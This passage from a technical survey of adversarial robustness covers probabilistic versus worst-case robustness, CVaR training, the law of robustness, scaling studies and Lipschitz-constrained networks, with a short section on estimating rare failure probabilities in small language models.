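Robey and colleagues also proved that ignoring some perturbations can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. For any $\alpha_0$ between 0 and 1/2, there is a class of classifiers that needs on the order of $\log_2(1/\alpha_0)$ examples at $\alpha=0$, but only a constant number for $\alpha$ between $\alpha_0$ and $1-\alpha_0$. For example, with $\alpha_0 = 2^{-100}$, the class needs on the order of 100 examples in the full worst case, but only a constant number if the learner can ignore one perturbation in $2^{100}$. The theorem does not apply to classes in general.

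For other classes the relaxation doesn't help. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, proved that for every $\alpha$ below 1 there is a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no learner can learn under the probabilistic measure if it must choose its predictor from that class. Montasser and colleagues had shown the same for the full worst case, using hidden points near the training images. A hidden point has probability zero and so doesn't affect the probabilistic measure, which is why Raman and colleagues enlarged the construction.

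In the construction, every classifier in the class misclassifies the same region around each image, which fills exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of the ball. No classifier fails on an image yet, because the misclassified fraction has to exceed $\alpha$. Each classifier then misclassifies a small extra region around each image on which it is supposed to fail. No two classifiers share an extra region, so the VC dimension stays at most 1, but for any subset of the images, some classifier fails on that subset.

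The construction depends on the jump at $\alpha$. Write $s$ for the fraction of an input's perturbations that the classifier gets wrong. Raman and colleagues showed that replacing the jump with a gradual rise, such as

$$\min(s/\alpha,\,1),$$

makes every class of finite VC dimension learnable by minimising this loss on the training set. The proof uses the fact that $s$ is an average. Applying one fixed perturbation rule to all the training inputs gives just another sample, on which the class has its usual Rademacher complexity, and averaging over rules cannot increase that complexity. A maximum lacks this property, since it can pick a different perturbation for every classifier and every input.

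When the loss counts mistakes, $\min(s/\alpha,1)$ equals the CVaR that Robey and colleagues use for training. The number of examples in the guarantee grows as $1/\alpha^2$, up to a logarithmic factor, so reducing $\alpha$ from 5% to 0.5% multiplies that number by about 100.

Even the measure with the jump becomes learnable if the learner, at level $\alpha$, only has to match the best classifier in the class at a stricter level. With enough examples, minimising robust training error also gives a classifier whose probabilistic error is almost as low as the lowest robust error in the class, whatever distribution the perturbations have. Adversarial training can thus generalise well in this weaker sense while its robust generalisation gap stays large. But for $\alpha=1\%$ and an excess error of 0.1, the guarantee requires about a million examples per unit of VC dimension, even before counting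 constants and logarithmic factors. For linear classifiers on MNIST images, that is about 785 million examples.

Raman and colleagues also considered training against a larger set of perturbations than the one used for testing. This works if every misclassified perturbation in the smaller set belongs to a small ball of misclassified perturbations in the larger set, which rules out isolated misclassified points.

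### Noise training and adversarial training compared

On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues reported that a network trained with CVaR classified at least 99% of random perturbations correctly for 88.6% of test images, compared with 82.9% for the best adversarially trained network in their comparison. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, tested such claims more widely, with 222 networks, seven data sets and ten architectures. They concluded that adversarial training usually improves both adversarial and probabilistic robustness, and suggested there may be little practical need for methods aimed only at the latter.

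The reported scores for probabilistic robustness leave out images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. The fifth column below multiplies these scores by clean accuracy to estimate the scores over all test images. The results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with random perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under C&W attack | At least 99% of perturbations right, among correctly classified images | The same, among all images | Seconds per epoch |
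|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 89.8% | 85% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 89% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 83% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 82% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 47.1% | 98.1% | 86% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 47.4% | 98.2% | 85% | 160 |

C&W is a strong attack named after Carlini and Wagner. KL-PGD is adversarial training with attacks that change the predicted class probabilities as much as possible. AT-PR compares several attacked versions of an image and picks the one surrounded by the largest region of errors.

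On this data set and at this radius, the three adversarial methods do best among correctly classified images. Among all images, plain noise training does best and standard adversarial training does worst, because its improvement comes with more errors on clean images. Counting all images fits the definition of robust error better, because that definition treats a misclassified clean image as a failure.

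Adversarial training has a clear advantage over noise training for larger perturbations. At 0.12 per pixel, four times the previous radius, the adversarially trained network is right on 94.9% of random perturbations and the noise-trained network on 70.5%, counting only images that each network classifies correctly when unperturbed. Multiplying by each network's clean accuracy gives about 80% and 66%.

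Zhang and colleagues also found smaller gaps between training and test performance for the probabilistic methods. In accuracy under a PGD attack, the gap was 25 percentage points for adversarial training, 1.1 for CVaR and 0.04 for uniform noise. The gap for uniform noise is small because that network resists almost no attacks on either training or test images. For random perturbations, the gaps were 11.4, 3.9 and 4.8 points respectively. These figures must include misclassified images, because a test score above 99% would limit the gap to less than one point.

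One proposed explanation is that the CVaR loss avoids the gradient jumps that weaken stability bounds for adversarial training. This fails for the one-dimensional linear classifier with loss $-ywx$. With uniform perturbations between $-\rho$ and $\rho$, CVaR equals $-ywx+(1-\alpha)\rho|w|$, so its gradient still jumps when $w$ changes sign. At $\alpha=1\%$, the jump is 99% as large as under the full worst case. It disappears only at $\alpha=1$, which is plain noise training.

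### An attacker looks for the ignored fraction

The main objection to ignoring some perturbations is that a real attacker will search for exactly those. In Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the CVaR-trained network that did well on random perturbations was only 0.7% accurate under a PGD attack. A smaller $\alpha$ may not solve this. In the Gaussian example with $d=784$, an input $0.21\rho$ from the boundary fails for only about one random perturbation in a billion, but an attacker can move it almost five times the distance needed to cross the boundary.

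Supporters reply that many applications need only keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level, and Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training overcompensates for a few rare events. This is reasonable when perturbations come from sensor noise or changes in lighting, provided that $\mu$ describes them well and $\alpha$ is small enough for the number of inputs the system will receive. It does not answer the objection when someone chooses the perturbation deliberately, because $R_\rho$ is still the relevant quantity and a high probabilistic score is only weak evidence about it.

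### One input at a time

The scale from average to worst case unifies different ways of combining the losses around a single input. Each setting of $q$ or $\alpha$ still gives one error on the training set and another on new data, and relating the two requires a separate argument, such as Raman and colleagues' complexity bound.

The setting does not determine the Lipschitz constant $L$ either. The jump function from the one-dimensional example has zero error at every setting when $\rho=0.1$, although its $L$ is infinite. More and colleagues' argument for a forced gap also holds for the power mean of the squared error for any $q\ge1$, but its link to $L$ comes from the noise and the slope, not the choice of $q$.

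### Rare failures of language models

A related problem for language models is estimating the probability of a failure too rare to appear in a random sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often random inputs from a specified distribution make a small model output a particular token (a word or part of a word). They selected tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, measured over about 4.3 billion model runs, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling, which draws more inputs likely to produce the token and then corrects for this, was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both did better than plain sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling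 often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation tended to overestimate their probabilities. Their own method, which reaches the rare event through a series of more common ones, was less biased, but extrapolation scored better when the evaluation penalised underestimates heavily. Both studies used models with at most four layers and single-token outputs, so they are far from measuring harmful behaviour over a long conversation. The probabilities also apply only to the chosen input distribution, and Wu and Hilton point out that a change in the inputs, especially a deliberate one, can make a rare failure much more common.

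## What measurements on trained networks show

Bubeck and Sellke's open problem grew out of measurements on trained networks, and researchers have since made many more. These measurements bear on whether robust test accuracy rises with model size as the law suggests, and whether networks with a smaller Lipschitz constant $L$ make fewer errors under attack on new data.

### The MNIST comparison

The robust accuracy of Madry and colleagues' MNIST networks jumped from about 10% to about 90% near 200,000 parameters, then rose slowly to about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke compared these sizes with $nd$, the smallest size at which $L$ can stay constant under their law. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, $nd$ lies between 0.9 and 9 million. The older rule of thumb, one parameter per training example, gives 60,000. The observed range overlaps the lower end of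 the law's range, so the law predicts the sizes better than the rule of thumb does.

The effective dimension is mostly a guess. Published estimates for MNIST are slightly above 10, but scale also matters because, for isoperimetry, a $d$-dimensional sphere of radius $r$ behaves like a unit sphere of dimension $d/r^2$. Ten dimensions are therefore equivalent to 40 at radius 1/2 and to 160 at radius 1/4.

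The noise level is also hard to estimate, because MNIST has few wrong labels. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively let $\sigma^2$ stand for the "difficult" part of the task, and estimate it at a couple of percent from the clean test error of reasonably good models. In the theorem, however, an image that is hard to read but has only one possible label adds nothing to $\sigma^2$. Bubeck and Sellke also acknowledge the mismatches in distance and robustness measure described at the start.

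The jump probably marks the size at which adversarial training starts to work at all. It does not look much like what the law predicts. At an effective dimension of 15, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ falls from 3 at 100,000 parameters to 2.1 at 200,000 and 1.5 at 400,000, with no threshold. A network that gives every image the same one of ten classes has 10% accuracy. Li and Li's small adversarially trained networks did this, and only much larger ones fitted the training set. The law applies only to networks that have done so.

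### The ImageNet prediction

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke counted 14 million images of about 200,000 values each, and assumed that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000. From this they estimated that a good robust model needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained robustly on ImageNet by then had between 100 million and 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

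Their range implies an effective dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would put $nd$ at 560 million, a size that robust networks had already reached. Most robustness experiments also use a smaller version of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images, which lowers $nd$ to 52 million if the dimension is 40. The threshold could therefore lie anywhere between about 50 million and 100 billion parameters, which makes the prediction very hard to test.

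### Size and data in adversarial training

A larger network usually comes with more training data, so a rising trend in robust accuracy does not by itself show what size contributes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied the two separately. They trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, against attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel. The images came from generative models of varying quality. A loss that mixes clean and attacked performance on real test images followed the formula

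$$\text{loss}\ \approx\ \frac{A}{p^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{n^{\beta}}+E .$$

The floor $E$ is the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data. Better artificial images lower both $B$ and $E$. Because the terms are added together, a larger network cannot make up for a shortage of images. With good images, ten times as much computation is best used for about 3 times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many images.

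The formula led to a network that was smaller and more robust than the previous record holder. The earlier network had 267 million parameters and was 70.69% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The new one had 79 million parameters, so it could process about 3.4 times as many images with the same amount of computation, and it reached 71.59%. The study's best network, a Wide ResNet with 94 layers trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images. It has roughly 365 million parameters, judging by the sizes of similar networks in the study.

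On RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy under per-pixel attacks rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trace this rise and find that more computation helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. They also find that some of the best methods are hard to reproduce exactly.

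Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best run. They attribute the ceiling partly to the attacks. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong, and for 727 of these the original label no longer seemed to fit. Without those images, the network's score rises to 79.49%. If the human labellers are credited with every image that the network classified correctly, they average about 90% on the full test set. This doesn't measure human robustness, because the attacks targeted the network, not the people.

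Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in CIFAR-10, and their results suggested that a classifier with no robust error could exist on that dataset. This can be true even if some points in the ball around an image look to people like another class, because a function can still give every point in the ball the image's original label.

The scaling runs provide little evidence about the 2021 law. With rare exceptions, each artificial image appeared only once in training, so the networks had little chance to memorise its label. The law's bound on $L$ increases with $n$, while in these runs more images lowered the robust loss. This does not contradict the law, which only covers networks that have memorised noise, but the benefit of size here must have some other source. This reasoning applies less clearly to the record run, because about one image in eight was a real CIFAR-10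 photograph that the network saw many times.

Some studies report a much stronger effect of network size, but for weaker attacks. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the average success rate of attacks falls by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, from nearly 50% for small networks to below 15% for the largest. The average covers random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, none of which involves a search for the worst perturbation within a radius. The fitted line would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters, so the trend cannot continue indefinitely.

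### Three estimates of the Lipschitz constant

To test the claim about $L$, one first has to measure it, and the exact value is out of reach for large networks. Experimenters use substitutes that can disagree completely. The ramp from the one-dimensional example is simple enough to compare them. As a two-layer ReLU network it is

$$f(x)=-1+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.4)-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.6).$$

The first layer can stretch a vector by $\sqrt2$ and the second by $10\sqrt2$, so multiplying these factors gives an upper bound of 20 on $L$, whose true value is 10. The bound is too high because it allows for both neurons pushing the output in the same direction at once, which they never do. Slopes measured only at the training inputs, or within 0.1 of them, are 0. This local value underestimates $L$, but it describes exactly what an attacker with $\rho=0.1$ can exploit.

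Luo analyses how an upper bound on $L$ evolves during training, and lists unbounded growth near convergence among the implications, but $L$ itself need not grow when the upper bound does. The slopes measured in the two-layer tests by Bubeck and colleagues and by Shmalo only bound $L$ from below, so $L$ may change differently from these slopes as the network gets wider.

The law sets a lower bound on $L$, so finding a slope above that bound is consistent with it. Only an upper bound on $L$ that falls below the law's value, for a network that fits noise, would refute the law. The usual upper bounds, computed as products over layers, are far too large to do this.

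### Correlations across 1,344 networks

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 to find which measurements on the training set correlate with robustness on new images. They varied eight settings, including architecture, training method, extra data and early stopping, and attacked every network with ten PGD steps that could change each pixel by at most 8/255. Some networks classified every attacked training image correctly, but none exceeded 65% accuracy on attacked test images.

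They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares networks in pairs. It is the share of pairs that two quantities rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. A value of $-0.40$ means the quantities rank about 70% of pairs in opposite ways.

| Measure | Correlation with robust generalisation gap | Correlation with robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.03 | 0.02 |
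| Product of the layers' stretch factors | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Size of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Probability margin on attacked training images | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The probability margin is the probability that the network gives to the right class minus the highest probability of any other class.

Networks with a smaller local Lipschitz estimate tend to have higher robust test accuracy. The correlation averages $-0.45$ among networks trained with the same method, so the relationship is not just a difference between methods. The upper bound on $L$ hardly predicts accuracy, and its correlation shrinks to $-0.06$ when the architecture is fixed. Rescaling may be part of the reason, since it changes the bound without changing any of the network's decisions.

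But a smaller local estimate also goes with a *larger* robust generalisation gap. We would expect this sign from More and colleagues' argument, because a smooth function that has memorised noise must have a gap. A simpler explanation is that ordinary training produces steep networks that fail under attack on training and test images alike, so they have almost no gap. Adversarial training makes networks less steep and improves robust training accuracy more than robust test accuracy, which opens the gap. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks with a similar loss on attacked training images, the correlation between the local estimate and the gap weakened to $-0.11$.

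According to *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024), such correlations imply that increasing margin and smoothness beyond some threshold may worsen robust generalisation. For the networks in the table, however, a larger margin on attacked training images goes with both a larger gap and higher robust test accuracy, so a larger gap need not mean a larger error. The warning still has some support, since the most robust networks had a moderate loss on attacked training images and reducing that loss further did not help, which fits the robust overfitting described earlier.

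The near-zero correlation between the number of parameters and the gap is only weak evidence that size has no effect. The study had only three architectures, all ResNets, and other settings changed the gap far more. Pooling networks trained in different ways can also hide a real trend (Simpson's paradox). For instance, a measure of decision boundary thickness had no correlation with the gap across all networks but a strong one among those that used standard adversarial training.

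Studies of ordinary generalisation have run into the same problem. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) made 1.6 million comparisons involving 24 measures and found none that tracked test error in every setting, although some had looked reliable on average. *Position* (2025) argues that many measures are fragile, meaning that they are less stable than test performance under modest changes in training, and that this makes it hard to tell whether a measure reflects a cause of good generalisation. A correlation between slope and robust accuracy is hard to interpret for the same reason, since adversarial training could lower both the slope and the robust error without one causing the other.

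### Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant

One way round this is to fix $L$ in advance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) is an introduction to a decade of work on networks whose layers have controlled Lipschitz constants. A single run of such a network gives a decision and a radius within which no attack can change it. The radius is computed from the margin and the bound on $L$, as described earlier. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a radius of at least $\rho$.

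A tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$ gives a stronger guarantee. One approach is to bound $L$ for the whole network at once with a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note that this scales poorly, and replace the large constraint with smaller, randomly projected ones for each layer.

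Another approach uses layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, so each layer and their composition have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, together with shifts of the image and an activation that takes the absolute value of some coordinates. An ordinary gradient step would destroy orthogonality, so training multiplies each matrix by another that is very nearly orthogonal and close to the identity, then corrects the accumulated rounding errors once per pass through the data. This requires little enough computation to train networks with 2 billion parameters.

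The results on CIFAR-10, for Euclidean attacks, separate size from data fairly well.

| Parameters | Extra artificial images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

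Without extra training images, the fourfold increase in network size raises certified accuracy at the smallest radius and lowers it at the largest, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Adding images at a fixed network size raises certified accuracy at 108/255 by 11.6 points, and then doubling the size adds another 0.9. Because all four networks have $L\le1$, the differences between them come from how large a margin each network achieves on images it was not trained on.

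A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound because it can miss successful perturbations. For the largest network in the table, the true robust accuracy at 108/255 is between 55.8% and its clean accuracy of 92.7%. Rice and colleagues' adversarially trained network, at its best point in training, had an accuracy of 71.6% under attack at the larger radius of 128/255. One network may be more robust, and the certificate may miss some robustness, but these figures cannot show how much each contributes to the difference of about 16 points. The limit $L\le1$ is not itself an obstacle because, as noted earlier, it does not restrict a classifier's decisions.

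On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose steadily with network size. In tests on 400 of the classes, with a Euclidean radius of 1 and a depth of 32 layers, it went from 22.9% to 30.0% as the networks grew from about 64 million to 1 billion parameters. Each doubling added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no jump like the one on MNIST. The effect of depth is harder to judge, because the paper gives two results, 26.8% and 28.9%, for what appears to be the same 128-layer network.

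On the full set of classes, the largest networks scored as follows.

| Parameters | Certified at radius 36/255 | Clean accuracy, same network | Certified at radius 1 | Clean accuracy, same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 40.3% | 55.9% | 21.1% | 40.2% |
| 2 billion | 41.2% | 57.0% | 22.4% | 41.0% |

Two billion parameters is a fifth of Bubeck and Sellke's lower figure for ImageNet, but well above the 52 million that follows from 40 dimensions and 1.3 million images. With either figure, a robust accuracy this low at that size would not contradict the law, because the law does not imply that a large enough network is robust.

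These networks may not meet the law's premise either. Hu and colleagues observe that models of this kind often underfit even small data sets such as CIFAR-100, and a network that underfits has not memorised noise. But these networks do have the upper bound on $L$ that a test of the law requires. One could flip a known share of the training labels at random, require the scores to match the labels under squared error, and record how many parameters a network with $L\le1$ needs to fit the flipped labels too.
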